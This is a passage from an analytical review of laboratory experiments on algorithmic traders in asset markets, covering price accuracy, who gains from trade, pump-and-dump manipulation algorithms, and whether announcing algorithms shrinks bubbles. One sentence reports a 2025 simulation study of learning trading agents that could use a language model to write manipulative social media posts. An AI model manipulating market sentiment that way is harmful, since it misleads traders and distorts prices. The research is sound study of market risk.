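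The limit-order algorithm posted an ask 5 above the share's expected value and a bid 5 below it. If someone offered a better price, it improved on that price by 1, as long as it would still make a profit of at least 1. Before the news, the expected value was 50, so the algorithm asked 55. If a person asked 54, it asked 53. When the news came, it moved its own offers but did not trade against other traders' stale orders.

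Both algorithms made prices more accurate. Corgnet and colleagues measured how often trades took place at prices between the two groups' valuations of the share, such as between 50 and 60 before the news. When all the traders were people, 51 percent of trades fell within this range, compared with 65 percent with the market-order algorithm and 75 percent with the limit-order algorithm. The limit-order algorithm's improvement is partly built in, because the researchers gave it the correct value and programmed it to quote prices nearby. But people also saw the correct value on their screens, and without an algorithm they made almost half of their trades outside the range.

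The market-order algorithm posted no prices, so part of its effect probably came from changes in how people traded. People lost money when they left a bad offer in the order book, because the algorithm would accept it almost instantly. Over the 20 rounds, they learned not to leave such offers, and the number of trades in the first second after the news moved closer to the number in markets without an algorithm.

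### Who received the gains from trade?

In Corgnet and colleagues' experiment, the markets without an algorithm realised only 35 percent of the possible gains, which left much more room for an algorithm to help than in the earlier experiments. People in those experiments usually realised over 90 percent, but each trader could only buy or only sell, and the value of a unit didn't change halfway through.

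The next table shows how the gains were divided in an average round. The researchers report the percentages and people's average payoffs, and the remaining figures follow from these.

| Large trader | Share of possible gains | Total gain | Gain of the seven other traders | Gain of the large trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 35% | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| Limit-order algorithm | 60% | 120 | 77 | 43 |
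| Market-order algorithm | 43% | 86 | −11 | 97 |

The limit-order algorithm increased the total gain by about 50 units per round and kept nearly all of the increase. The other seven traders, who were people in every version, did about as well as before. Corgnet and colleagues attribute 65 percent of the increase to more accurate prices and 9 percent to more trades. This analysis was exploratory. It counts a price as accurate if both types of trader could benefit from it, so a close connection with gains from trade is unsurprising.

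With the market-order algorithm, the increase in the total gain was small enough to be due to chance. But the other seven traders earned 86 units less than they did with a human large trader. This wiped out their gains from trading and left them, on average, slightly worse off than if they had never traded. Corgnet and colleagues describe the loss as a 2 percent drop in payoffs. The percentage is small because most of a payoff is the value of the cash and shares that people started with.

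Most of the harm came from stale orders, which are offers people had not yet withdrawn when the news arrived. The algorithm caused about 2.5 extra trades within a second of the news, nearly all of them at the expense of people with such offers. In the researchers' statistical model, these trades account for 93 percent of people's losses. In half of the rounds, the screen showed the exact second the news would arrive, so people could have cancelled their offers in time, but knowing the time made no significant difference to the main results.

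The algorithms also affected people differently. Corgnet and colleagues gave everyone four cognitive reflection questions and compared those who answered at least one correctly with those who answered none. A person who never traded would have ended an average round with 624 units, and the table shows how far above or below that amount each group finished.

| Large trader | At least one correct answer | No correct answer |
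|---|---|---|
| Person | +33 | −20 |
| Limit-order algorithm | +23 | −1 |
| Market-order algorithm | +4 | −15 |

Corgnet and colleagues conclude that both algorithms can benefit unsophisticated traders, because the difference in earnings between them and better traders shrank. That is plausible for the limit-order algorithm. People without a correct answer lost 20 units per round when they traded only with other people, and almost nothing when the algorithm offered them fair prices, though the evidence for this improvement is only suggestive. With the market-order algorithm, the difference shrank mainly because the better traders lost most of their gains. They traded with the algorithm more often, and the share of their trades that implied a loss rose from 23 to 36 percent. The weaker traders became more cautious and traded less.

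The usual measures of market quality would not show any of these losses. Compared with markets without one, markets with the market-order algorithm had more accurate prices, about half the volatility, and about the same bid–ask spread. A regulator who saw only exchange records would probably conclude that the algorithm had improved the market.

### Should exchanges favour makers?

Some exchanges charge traders who accept offers and pay a rebate to those who post them. Angerer and colleagues think their results support such pricing, as do Corgnet and colleagues, because the algorithms that posted offers improved price accuracy the most. Without it, trading firms may prefer the more harmful algorithms, which accept offers. In Corgnet and colleagues' market, the market-order algorithm, which accepted offers, earned about 50 units more per round than the limit-order algorithm, which posted them.

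However, neither experiment tested fees or rebates, and neither found that people earned more when a maker was present. The maker in the twin-share market already took more from people than either taker did, and a rebate would have added to its gains.

Competition between makers might help the other traders more. Each market had only one algorithm, and Angerer and colleagues expect that several would improve prices further and leave people with more of the money. The limit-order algorithm's pricing rule suggests how. With no competitor, it asks 55 for a share worth 50 to itself and 60 to the buyer, so the two split the gain equally. Two copies would undercut each other one unit at a time until both asked 51, leaving the buyer with 9 units of the 10-unit gain.

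## Can an algorithm distort prices and mislead human traders?

An algorithm can try to distort prices, whereas arbitrage and news-trading algorithms profit from prices that are already wrong. In a pump-and-dump scheme, a trader pushes up a share's price and then sells to people who think the rise is genuine. Manipulation is illegal, so data from real exchanges are scarce. Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz studied manipulation in two laboratory experiments that used the same kind of algorithm.

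### Buying early and selling later

In *Price Manipulation in an Experimental Asset Market* (2009), twelve people traded a share that would pay either a high or a low amount. Three of them knew which it would be. The others knew only that both amounts were possible and that some traders had better information. Each person started with two of the 24 shares, and nobody could sell borrowed shares.

In half of the experiment's two conditions, an algorithm joined as an additional trader with no information about the value. The subjects knew it was there but not what it would do. According to Bao and colleagues, it worked as follows:

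- It waited until the market had been open for 25 seconds, then bid slightly more than the best existing bid.
- After each purchase it paused for a few seconds and bid again, until it had bought ten shares.
- It then sold shares by repeatedly undercutting the best ask, and stopped 50 seconds before the market closed.

When the share's value was low, the last price of the round was significantly higher with the algorithm than without it, even though the algorithm was selling by then. When the value was high, the price reflected it very well with or without the algorithm.

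The algorithm sometimes made a profit but lost money on average. Manipulation can still be worthwhile if the manipulator gains elsewhere. Prices in prediction markets serve as forecasts that people use to make decisions, so someone might accept trading losses to influence a policy. Fear of such manipulation helped end a planned market on geopolitical events in 2003.

### Why people misread the algorithm's orders

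Veiga and Vorsatz, in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (2008), attribute the earlier result to some uninformed traders, who took the algorithm's early bids as a sign that insiders were buying. They raised their estimate of the share's value and bought too, which drove the price even higher.

The inference would have been reasonable in a market without the algorithm. Suppose a share is worth 500 or 100 with equal chance, and heavy early buying occurs in a fraction *h* of high-value rounds and a fraction *l* of low-value rounds. After seeing such buying, a trader should conclude that

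chance of a high value = *h* / (*h* + *l*)

If *h* is 0.8 and *l* is 0.2, the chance that the share is worth 500 is 80 percent, so its average value is 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 100 = 420. An algorithm that always buys early makes both *h* and *l* equal to 1, so traders can't infer anything about the value from early buying, and the share is worth 300 on average. A trader who reasons as if only insiders bought early would pay up to 420 for a share that may be worth 100.

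The subjects knew a computer was trading, so they had some reason for doubt. If a trader thinks there is an even chance that the computer always buys early, *h* becomes 0.9 and *l* becomes 0.6. The chance of a high value is then 60 percent and the share is worth 340. The trader's mistake is smaller in this example, but to avoid it entirely the trader would have to know the algorithm's strategy.

### What happens when insiders know less?

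Veiga and Vorsatz (2010), in *Information aggregation in experimental asset markets in the presence of a manipulator*, varied how much the insiders knew. The 2008 paper, the working version of this study, gives the details. The experiment had 432 students in 36 sessions of twelve at Maastricht University. A share was worth 125, 375 or 525 with equal probability, and everyone started each five-minute round with four shares and a loan of 25,000.

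In one version, four people knew the share's exact value. In the other two, either six people or all twelve received a hint that ruled out one wrong value. If the share was worth 125, half of them learned that it wasn't worth 375, and the other half that it wasn't worth 525. The two hints together were enough to work out the value, but each person had only one.

The researchers ran each version with and without the algorithm, which again bought ten shares and then sold them along with the four it started with. The table shows prices when the share was worth 125.

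| Who had information | Average price without algorithm | Average price with algorithm | Last price without algorithm | Last price with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people knew the value | 234 | 303 | 213 | 237 |
| Six people had a hint | 353 | 360 | 346 | 338 |
| Twelve people had a hint | 334 | 350 | 311 | 323 |

The algorithm significantly raised the average price only when four people knew the value and the value was 125. Even then, it had no significant effect on the last price. In this experiment the effect had largely faded by the end of the round, although Bao and colleagues describe it as lasting.

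The evidence for the effect is moderate. Veiga and Vorsatz compared average prices in nine situations, three values in each of three versions, and found one significant difference (p = 0.046). If the algorithm had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 35 percent of the time. However, the earlier experiment had found an effect in the same situation, so chance is a less likely explanation. The manipulation often succeeded in three of the six sessions and failed in the other three.

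Prices in the markets with the algorithm were also higher from the first trade. The algorithm waited 25 seconds before bidding, so people may have made some of the first trades before it did anything. Part of the difference could therefore be due to chance or to an announcement effect.

Veiga and Vorsatz think the algorithm had less influence in the versions with hints because early purchases are convincing only if some traders are certain of the value. The result fits this explanation. It also counts against the idea that ten extra purchases automatically raise the price, since the algorithm followed the same routine in every version. But without the algorithm, prices in the versions with hints were already around 340 or 350, about what someone with no information would pay, since the three possible values average 342. When four people knew the value, their selling brought the average price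 down to 234, which left the algorithm more room to raise it.

With the algorithm, the average price in that version was 303, still below 342, so on average the algorithm may have hidden the insiders' selling more than it convinced people that the share was valuable. Uninformed traders would overpay in either case, but for different reasons. Asking them during the round what they thought the share was worth would help show which reason applied.

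### Partly informed traders can be misled too

Someone who knows that a share isn't worth 375 still has to decide between 125 and 525. An early price rise suggests 525, so this person may be easier to mislead than someone who has ruled out 525.

The payoffs support this. When all twelve people had hints and the share was worth 125, those who had ruled out 375 earned an average of 339 per round without the algorithm and 5 with it. They would have earned 500 by keeping their four shares. The algorithm barely changed the average price, so the harm would not have shown up in a study of prices alone.

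When only six people had hints, the traders with no information lost the most. Their average payoff fell from 1,317 to 1,230 per round. When four people knew the exact value, it fell from 1,274 to 1,238, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

### Did the manipulation pay?

In the second experiment, the algorithm earned more on average than the 1,367 per round a trader would get by never trading. Veiga and Vorsatz conclude that manipulation is individually rational, meaning that a trader who cares only about profit has a reason to do it.

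But the algorithm earned the least in the version where it raised prices the most. It also sold its own four shares every round, which alone could have been profitable because low-value shares were overpriced by more than high-value shares were underpriced. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of what a trader would have earned by selling four shares at the average price in markets without the algorithm.

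| Who had information | Algorithm's payoff per round | Payoff from selling four shares without manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Four people knew the value | 1,391 | 1,460 |
| Six people had a hint | 1,465 | 1,489 |
| Twelve people had a hint | 1,502 | 1,525 |

In each version, selling the four shares would have earned more than the algorithm did. This calculation ignores how these sales would have affected the price, but it suggests that the algorithm made money because shares were overpriced in general, and that buying and reselling ten more didn't help. Its profit is therefore weak evidence that manipulation is profitable. To test this, the researchers could have added an algorithm that only sold its initial shares.

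### Could insiders have stopped it?

An insider who knows that a share is overpriced can profit by selling, which should bring the price down. But the ban on short selling means that insiders can sell only the shares they hold. In the second experiment, an insider started with enough cash to buy 47 shares at 525 but had only four shares to sell. This may explain why the algorithm distorted prices only when the value was low. When the value was high, insiders could keep buying until the price rose to match it.

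The number of shares may also explain why the effect lasted until the end of the round in the first experiment but not in the second.

| | First experiment | Second experiment, four people knew the value |
|---|---|---|
| Shares each person started with | 2 | 4 |
| Shares all insiders started with | 6 | 16 |
| Shares the algorithm bought | 10 | 10 |
| Algorithm's purchases as a share of people's initial holdings | 42% | 21% |

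In the first experiment, the insiders together started with fewer shares than the algorithm bought, so they couldn't have met its demand without buying some back. Veiga and Vorsatz also attribute the weaker effect in the second experiment to the larger number of shares and insiders. Since both changed, we can't tell which mattered more.

Veiga and Vorsatz also tested short selling without an algorithm. In *The Effect of Short–Selling on the Aggregation of Information* (2008), they let everyone sell up to ten borrowed shares in the version where six people had hints. When the share was worth 125, the last price fell from 346 to 283, closer to the true value but still far above it. When the share was worth 525, the last price also fell, from 423 to 389, further from the true value.

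The ban on short selling therefore probably accounts for some of the overpricing. But lifting the ban made high-value shares even more underpriced. It also cost the uninformed traders 143 per round, more than the 87 they lost to the algorithm in the same version. Nobody has combined short selling with the manipulating algorithm, so we don't know whether insiders would use short selling to stop the manipulation.

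### Would it help to know the manipulator's aim?

The algorithm may also have misled people because nobody told them its strategy. A 2006 experiment with human manipulators seems to support this. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some subjects extra if the median price was high, and everyone knew what these traders were trying to do. According to Veiga and Vorsatz's summary, the manipulators bid more, as expected, but the other traders offset this and prices remained as accurate as before.

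The comparison doesn't show whether disclosure protects a market or whether people resist human manipulators better than algorithms, because the experiments differed in both the type of manipulator and what the other traders knew about it. They also differed in how the manipulators traded, since a person can change tactics when a plan fails, while the algorithm repeated its routine regardless of what happened. To separate these effects, a researcher could run the same market with human and algorithmic manipulators and reveal their aim to only half of the groups in each case.

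Human manipulators sometimes succeed too. In *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2011) gave people incentives similar to those in many real cases of manipulation. The manipulators made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price. Other traders tried to profit by counteracting them. Even the possibility of manipulation changed how people traded and reduced liquidity.

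Warning people about manipulation can therefore lead them to make worse decisions. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, had subjects in the role of managers use market prices to choose a policy. When the managers suspected manipulation, they relied on prices less and chose worse policies, even if nobody was manipulating the market. In the earlier example, a trader who sees early buying and suspects the computer is behind it values the share at 340 instead of 420, which is a mistake if the buyers are insiders.

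Requiring insiders to disclose their trades might avoid this problem, and Bao and colleagues see the two experiments with the algorithm as an argument for doing so. If uninformed traders could see at once which purchases came from insiders, they could ignore the algorithm's purchases without distrusting every price rise. Neither experiment tested such a rule. It would also reduce insiders' profits, so insiders might put less effort into finding information.

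### Manipulation in simulated markets

Bao and colleagues were surprised that so few laboratory experiments study manipulation. Later work has mostly used human manipulators, studied what people do when they only expect a manipulating algorithm, or had no human traders. In *An Experimental Analysis of Dynamic Informed Trading* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), for example, people with private information about a share's value traded at prices set by a computer, and some of them traded manipulatively.

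In *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation*, Fonseca i Casas and Montero Montero recreated Veiga and Vorsatz's first experiment as a computer simulation. Their virtual traders differ in experience, resistance to stress, dependence on others' opinions, and whether they decide by analysis or intuition. The researchers chose how these traits affect trading without checking their choices against real traders' behaviour. So even if the simulated prices resemble the original ones, that doesn't confirm that people were misled for the reasons built into the simulation.

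Simulations can still show which trading rules are vulnerable. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tested spoofing, in which a trader posts large orders to fake demand or supply and then cancels them. Over 1,160 simulated days of trading, the spoofing algorithm harmed programs that used the order book to predict prices. Reading other traders' orders is usually an advantage, but it also lets a spoofer mislead these programs with false orders. Programs that traded at random or on their own estimate of the share's value did better with spoofing than without it, presumably because the order-book readers could no longer exploit them.

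Newer algorithms can do more than place orders. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) studied whether a trading algorithm that learns by trial and error would manipulate a simulated market when it could use a language model to write social media posts. No people traded in that market, so the study can't show whether such posts would mislead human traders. Veiga and Vorsatz's algorithm misled people with a much cruder method, but those people had been told it was in the market.

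## Do bubbles shrink when people know or believe that algorithms are trading?

A trader who pays more for a share than its dividends are worth usually hopes to sell it for even more. Whether that makes sense depends on how others will trade, and not knowing this is called strategic uncertainty. Smith, Suchanek and Williams suspected that it caused the bubbles in their 1988 experiments. If so, telling people that some of the traders are algorithms could shrink a bubble, because people may expect an algorithm to trade more rationally than a student. It could also enlarge the bubble if people have no idea what the algorithms will do.

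A simpler explanation for bubbles is that subjects are confused. The share in these markets loses value on a fixed schedule, which few real shares do, and some subjects may not grasp this. In experiments by Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl, mispricing was much smaller when the instructions described the share as stock in a gold mine that would run out. Telling subjects about algorithms would do less to prevent a bubble caused by this kind of confusion.

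### Separating doubt about others from confusion

*It is Not Just Confusion!* (Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa, 2017) used algorithms to estimate how much each cause contributes. It compared people's price forecasts in two kinds of market, one with six human traders and one with a single person and five algorithms.

The share lasted ten periods and paid a fixed dividend of 12 in each, so its fundamental value fell from 120 in the first period to 12 in the last. Everyone had a table of these values. Akiyama and colleagues used a call market rather than a continuous double auction, so everyone submitted orders at the same time and all trades took place at one price. Each algorithm offered to buy and to sell at exactly the fundamental value. Subjects who faced the algorithms knew this rule, while those in the all-human markets heard nothing about algorithms.

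Comparing prices would have been pointless, because the five algorithms kept the price at fundamental value almost by themselves. The researchers therefore asked each subject, before any trading, to predict the price in all ten periods, and paid a bonus for accurate predictions. They measured how far the predictions were from fundamental value:

forecast deviation = (1/10) × Σ |forecast − FV| / 66

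The fundamental value averages 66 over the ten periods. Someone who expects a constant price of 66 is off by 30 on average and scores 0.45.

A person who faces the five algorithms and understands the market should predict the fundamental value every time, so any deviation from it must come from confusion. In an all-human market, a person may also deviate because they expect other people to pay the wrong price. The difference in deviation between the two markets is therefore an estimate of strategic uncertainty.

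| Subjects | Median deviation, six people | Median deviation, one person and five algorithms | Due to confusion | Due to strategic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 173 | 0.583 | 0.315 | 54% | 46% |
| Perfect score on the cognitive reflection test | 0.570 | 0.183 | 32% | 68% |

People with a perfect score on the cognitive reflection test made forecasts much closer to fundamental value when they faced algorithms than when they faced other people. In the all-human markets, their forecasts were about as far off as everyone else's. They apparently understood what the share was worth but expected the other traders not to. The type of market made no significant difference to the forecasts of people with lower scores.

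The overall split of 54 to 46 percent is uncertain for two reasons. First, 48 percent of the subjects who faced algorithms had a perfect score, compared with 29 percent in the all-human markets. Subjects with perfect scores made the best forecasts when they faced algorithms, so the imbalance probably exaggerates the estimate of strategic uncertainty. Second, the explanation of the algorithms' rule may have cleared up some confusion, because subjects learned from it that the table's values were the prices at which most of the market would trade.

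An experiment by Stephen Cheung, Morten Hedegaard and Stefan Palan supports the general conclusion without using algorithms. They trained all subjects thoroughly on the share's fundamental value. According to Akiyama and colleagues, the training reduced mispricing only when subjects knew that everyone else had received it.

Knowing that the other traders are predictable can therefore bring expectations closer to fundamental value. But these subjects knew exactly what the algorithms would do, and the algorithms made up five sixths of the market. On a real exchange, people know only that some of the other traders are probably programs.

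### A bubble market with an imagined algorithm

In *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) compared markets in which no algorithm traded and found that bubbles were smaller when people thought an algorithm might be trading.

The design closely followed the 1988 bubble experiments, with six traders and 15 one-minute rounds. The share's fundamental value began at 360 and fell by 24 each round, and everyone had a printed table of these values. Each trader started with four shares and 720 in cash, which Farjam and Kirchkamp describe as close to the minimum needed to produce a bubble.

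The researchers wanted all subjects to imagine roughly the same algorithm but didn't want to impose their own idea of one. So they had twelve earlier subjects trade in the same market, then asked them how a program would trade there, how it would differ from a person, how it would affect the market, and how it would change their own trading. They turned the answers into a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type, words for what a program would do in green, and words for what it would not do in red.

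All subjects in the main experiment saw this word cloud and heard that the algorithm had a program to match. Only then did they learn which kind of market they were in. Experimental economists have a rule against lying to subjects, so Farjam and Kirchkamp could not simply announce an algorithm that didn't exist. They used three conditions instead:

- In condition A, six people traded and knew that no algorithm was present.
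- In condition B, six people traded and knew only that they were in either B or C.
- In condition C, five people traded with a real algorithm and had the same information as those in B.

Because of condition C, what the people in B were told was true. The main comparison is between A and B, which each had 12 markets and 72 people. The researchers recruited only men, to limit differences in attitudes to risk. They also told subjects that a person who wasn't trading would receive the algorithm's earnings, so that nobody would trade differently just because they thought the money went to no one.

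Prices followed the usual pattern of bubble and crash in both conditions. To compare the size of the bubbles, Farjam and Kirchkamp took the average deviation from fundamental value at each moment and estimated how much larger or smaller it was in each condition:

price − FV = constant + (1 + β) × average deviation at that moment

They also adjusted for the buyer's and seller's attitudes to risk and loss and for their overconfidence. The estimate of β was −0.25 when an algorithm might be present and +0.05 when people knew there was none. Without these adjustments, deviations were a little under 30 percent smaller when people thought an algorithm might be present.

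Farjam and Kirchkamp put the odds that this difference is real at 20,000 to 1, which is far too confident. Their model allows for some markets having higher or lower prices throughout, but not for some having bigger bubbles. It therefore treats the many trades within one bubble as nearly independent evidence about bubble size, although the experiment had only 12 bubbles of each kind in the first market and 12 more from the same groups in the second.

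The evidence on other effects is weak. In the first working version of the paper, from February 2015, Farjam and Kirchkamp saw no clear effect on trading speed or on how much prices jumped from one trade to the next. By November, they described similar estimates as "positive evidence" of faster trading and smaller jumps, although both estimates were still compatible with no effect.

It is also unclear how many people believed that an algorithm was trading. After two full markets, only 13 of the 72 people in condition B thought that one had been active. Farjam and Kirchkamp infer that people must have been quite uncertain at the beginning, which is plausible, but they didn't ask people then.

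### Why might an absent algorithm shrink a bubble?

Farjam and Kirchkamp can only guess at the reason. One possibility is that people expect the algorithm to trade rationally, which makes speculation look riskier. Suppose someone considers paying 300 for a share in round 6, when it is worth 240. The dividend averages 24, so to break even the buyer must resell the share for 276 in the next round, when it will be worth 216.

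Now suppose the buyer thinks there is an even chance that an algorithm will be selling shares at their fundamental value, which would force the buyer to sell for 216 too. To break even on average, the buyer must be able to sell at a price R if the algorithm isn't there, where

24 + ½ × 216 + ½ × R = 300

This gives R = 336. The buyer could previously accept a fall in price from 300 to 276, but now needs the price to rise by 36 even as the share loses value. Few people would work this out during a one-minute round, but a general sense that an algorithm might interfere with the resale would also make them less willing to buy.

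The argument depends on what kind of algorithm buyers imagine. If they expect a program that drives prices up, buying early and selling to others becomes more attractive, so the same announcement could make a bubble larger.

### Announcements that didn't help

Jacob-Leal and Hanaki (2024), in *Algorithmic trading, what if it is just an illusion?*, also studied human-only markets in which people thought they might meet an algorithm, but described two specific strategies to participants. One group read about spoofing, the use of fake orders to mislead others. Another read about market making, posting offers to both buy and sell so that others can trade easily. A third group read nothing about algorithms. The study again used the 1988 type of market.

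In Jacob-Leal and Hanaki's 2018 working paper, people who thought an algorithm might be present made initial price forecasts that were further from fundamental value. Their forecasts were also more volatile, and they waited longer before placing their first orders. Bao and colleagues add that the initial forecasts were higher on average. Akiyama and colleagues found the opposite for people who knew that the algorithms would trade at fundamental value.

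The effect on actual prices is less clear. Bao and colleagues write in their survey that the announcements had no effect on prices, but later write that prices in the same experiment deviated more from fundamental value after either announcement. The increase may not have been statistically significant, and nothing in their account suggests that the announcements made bubbles smaller.

The two descriptions had surprisingly similar effects. People should have worried more about a spoofer, which takes advantage of other traders, than about a market maker, which is supposed to help them. Perhaps they reacted mainly to the presence of an unfamiliar trader and waited to see what it would do, which would explain why they placed their first orders late. Neither strategy gives people a reason to expect the price to stay near fundamental value, because even a market maker can post offers around a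 price that is much too high.

Angerer and colleagues included a similar test in their experiment with two linked shares. Some of the groups without an algorithm knew that one might take part, but not how it would trade, and the others heard nothing about algorithms. Bao and colleagues report that the announcement made no difference to how close prices were to fundamental value. However, prices were mostly below that value, so there was hardly a bubble to shrink.

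### Disclosing an algorithm that is really there

Grossklags and Schmidt tested whether it helps to tell people that an algorithm is trading. They ran 18 sessions with six people each at a laboratory in Jena, Germany, in 2002. Six sessions had no algorithm, six had one that nobody mentioned, and six had one that the instructions disclosed.

People traded shares in five companies for 75 minutes. Each company had points, and a share's fundamental value was the company's percentage of all points. For example, a share in a company with 36 of 110 points was worth 32.7. In each of 12 rounds, one company's points changed. Everyone first received a private, somewhat inaccurate hint about the change, and learned the correct number four minutes later.

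A set of five shares, one from each company, was always worth 100, and anyone could buy a set from a bank or sell one to it at that price. The algorithm was an arbitrageur like Rietz's, which traded with the bank whenever people's bids for the five shares totaled more than 100 or their asks totaled less than 100. It had no information about the companies' points.

Grossklags and Schmidt measured price accuracy by dividing the lower of the price and the fundamental value by the higher. A score of 1 means the price equals the fundamental value. A share worth 30 scores 0.75 if it trades at either 22.50 or 40.

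| | No algorithm | Undisclosed algorithm | Disclosed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price accuracy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Average price of a set of five shares | 97.8 | 102.1 | 99.6 |
| Trades between people per session | 142 | 91 | 93 |

The prices of individual shares were less accurate with the undisclosed algorithm than in the human-only market. Disclosing the algorithm brought accuracy back to its level in the human-only market, but no higher. The price of a full set was close to 100 in all three conditions, so the arbitrageur had little to correct.

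The evidence for both effects is modest. Grossklags and Schmidt estimate that disclosure raised accuracy by 0.049 (standard error 0.024), which just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. In the same kind of analysis, the estimated harm from the undisclosed algorithm, 0.044, falls just short of that standard.

Grossklags and Schmidt suggest that the algorithm did harm by reducing trade between people. Only people had hints about the companies, so only their trades could bring this information into prices. When people knew about the algorithm, they traded more cautiously and closer to fundamental value, which made up for the loss.

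The table supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. Trade between people fell by the same amount, about a third, in both conditions with an algorithm, so it can't explain the difference between them. The other proposed cause is caution, but the researchers found no effect of disclosure on how much people traded. They infer caution from the prices it is supposed to explain.

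The wording of the announcement could also explain the result. Subjects were told, in the researchers' English translation, that the programmed trader "is informed as well as all human experiment participants". They could easily have taken this to mean that it knew as much about the companies as they did, although it had no such information. Subjects who believed that a fast, well-informed program was watching would have had good reason not to post careless offers.

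Farjam and Kirchkamp also object that only the people in the disclosed condition read anything about algorithms, so the reminder that such traders exist may have made them think harder about the market in general. Farjam and Kirchkamp avoided this problem by showing everyone the same word cloud.

### Why do the results conflict?

The experiments gave people very different information, and their markets differed too.

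| Experiment | What people knew about the algorithm | Did it trade? | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akiyama and colleagues | It trades at fundamental value | Yes | Forecasts closer to fundamental value |
| Farjam and Kirchkamp | It may be present and matches a word cloud | No | Smaller bubbles |
| Jacob-Leal and Hanaki | It may be present and either spoofs or makes a market | No | First forecasts further from fundamental value |
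| Angerer and colleagues | It may be present | No | None found |
| Grossklags and Schmidt | It is present and "informed" | Yes | More accurate prices than without disclosure |

Telling people about algorithms seems to have helped when it suggested that a trader in the market knew what the shares were worth. Akiyama and colleagues told their subjects this outright, and the announcement in Jena at least hinted at it. The word cloud may have had the same effect if the earlier subjects thought of programs as calculating and unemotional. When people heard only that an algorithm might be present, or that it followed a strategy unrelated to fundamental value, prices and forecasts did not improve or got worse.

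This guess is reasonable, but it was made to fit five results that were already known. Farjam and Kirchkamp asked the twelve earlier subjects what they expected a program to do, but they don't report asking the people who later saw the word cloud. Grossklags and Schmidt don't report asking their subjects either, so it isn't clear what either group imagined. Bao and colleagues think the format may also matter, since a word cloud could affect people differently from a written description of a strategy. A direct test would use one bubble market and one format and change only the description, for example from a program that trades at fundamental value to one that chases rising prices.

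Some of the conflict may also be chance, because each market counts as only one observation. With 12 markets per condition, as in Farjam and Kirchkamp's experiment, a difference has to be about 1.2 times the typical variation between markets for a standard test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With eight per condition, the difference has to be 1.5 times that variation, and with six, 1.8 times. Angerer and colleagues had 16 groups without an algorithm in total, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

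Small samples also make positive results less trustworthy. Only large differences reach statistical significance in a small sample, so significant results are likely to be overestimates. If the effect in Farjam and Kirchkamp's experiment exists, it is probably smaller than the measured reduction of almost 30 percent.

The evidence doesn't yet justify Farjam and Kirchkamp's suggestion that regulators could reduce bubbles by emphasising to people that they share the market with algorithms. The only other experiment that made a similar announcement in a bubble market found worse forecasts, and a regulator can't truthfully promise that the algorithms on an exchange trade at fundamental value.

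### Are people calmer when they trade with algorithms?

Farjam and Kirchkamp also consider an emotional explanation. In studies of computer games, players were less aroused when they believed their opponent was a program, and in market experiments, bubbles were larger when traders were excited. If people are calmer when they expect to trade with algorithms, bubbles could shrink even if nobody changes their mind about how rational the other traders are.

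Cominelli, Rho and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in hybrid financial markets*, measured the emotions of 72 people trading in Pisa, Italy. Each market had eight traders and two kinds of share, a speculative one whose fundamental value declined and one whose value stayed constant. Subjects knew how many of the eight traders were artificial, which was none in 3 sessions, four in 9 sessions and seven in 12 sessions. The researchers asked people how they felt, recorded their pulse and skin conductance, and analysed their facial expressions with software.

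The three methods gave different results. People's own reports showed no clear differences between the markets. Their skin reacted more strongly to individual events when all the traders were human, as one would expect if people are calmer with algorithms. But the software detected less anger, less attention and more boredom in the all-human markets than in those with seven algorithms. Cominelli and colleagues conclude that people have milder emotions when they trade with algorithms, but their facial data don't fit that conclusion well.

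Bubbles in the speculative share were larger when there were more algorithms. The average gap between price and fundamental value, as a percentage of each period's fundamental value, was 95 percentage points larger with four algorithms than in the all-human markets, and 160 points larger with seven. The same gap counts for more as the share's value declines, but the ranking of the three conditions is clear.

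The result is weak evidence about the effect of beliefs, because the algorithms were also trading. Two of them were market makers, and the rest were "noise traders" that the researchers had programmed to imitate inexperienced people in earlier bubble experiments. Cominelli and colleagues had predicted that adding more noise traders would enlarge the bubbles. A person who knows that seven of the eight traders are programs may stay calm, but can't do much to hold the price down if the programs keep bidding it up.

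## What happens when people choose and run the algorithms themselves?

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the algorithms and decided when they traded. On real exchanges, traders make these choices and can change them as the market moves. Few experiments have left the choices to the subjects. The most detailed is by Asparouhova and colleagues, who used the bubble market described at the beginning, in which a share's fundamental value falls from $7.50 to $0.50 over 15 periods. They ran 17 sessions with 137 people at two Australian universities.

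Next to the form for manual orders, each trader's screen had a panel for launching an algorithm. People could choose between two kinds:

- A maker kept a bid, an ask or both in the order book, at prices its owner had set.
- A taker monitored the order book and accepted any offer that met its owner's price.

Neither kind of algorithm changed its price on its own. Owners could keep trading by hand while an algorithm ran, and nobody could see whether an order came from a person or a program.

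In four sessions, people could only trade manually. In seven others, they could launch and stop algorithms whenever they liked. In three more, they could not stop an algorithm until the period ended, and in the last three, they also paid a penalty if they did not launch one within a time limit.

### Why might algorithms shrink a bubble?

Someone who launches a trading algorithm has to decide in advance what price to buy or sell at, and so must think about which prices to expect, while someone who trades by hand can react to each price as it appears. Experimenters who study games use a similar technique, the strategy method, in which subjects commit to a complete plan before play begins.

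Asparouhova and colleagues expected most people to base their plan on the fundamental value. Everyone had learned it from the instructions, and buying below it and selling above it is profitable on average whatever the other traders do. If everyone launched algorithms that did this, the algorithms would buy any share offered below the fundamental value and sell to anyone bidding above it, so the price would stay close to that value.

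The researchers expected bubbles to be smallest when people could not stop their algorithms, because a bad choice would then cost more and people would choose more carefully. They were less sure about compulsory use, since people rushing to avoid the penalty might choose badly. They also saw a risk that a committed algorithm with a fixed price might be trading on an outdated plan once a bubble had started, and that people who foresaw this might not want to launch one.

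### Bubbles as large as before

Algorithms did not make the bubbles smaller. The table shows average and absolute mispricing in cents.

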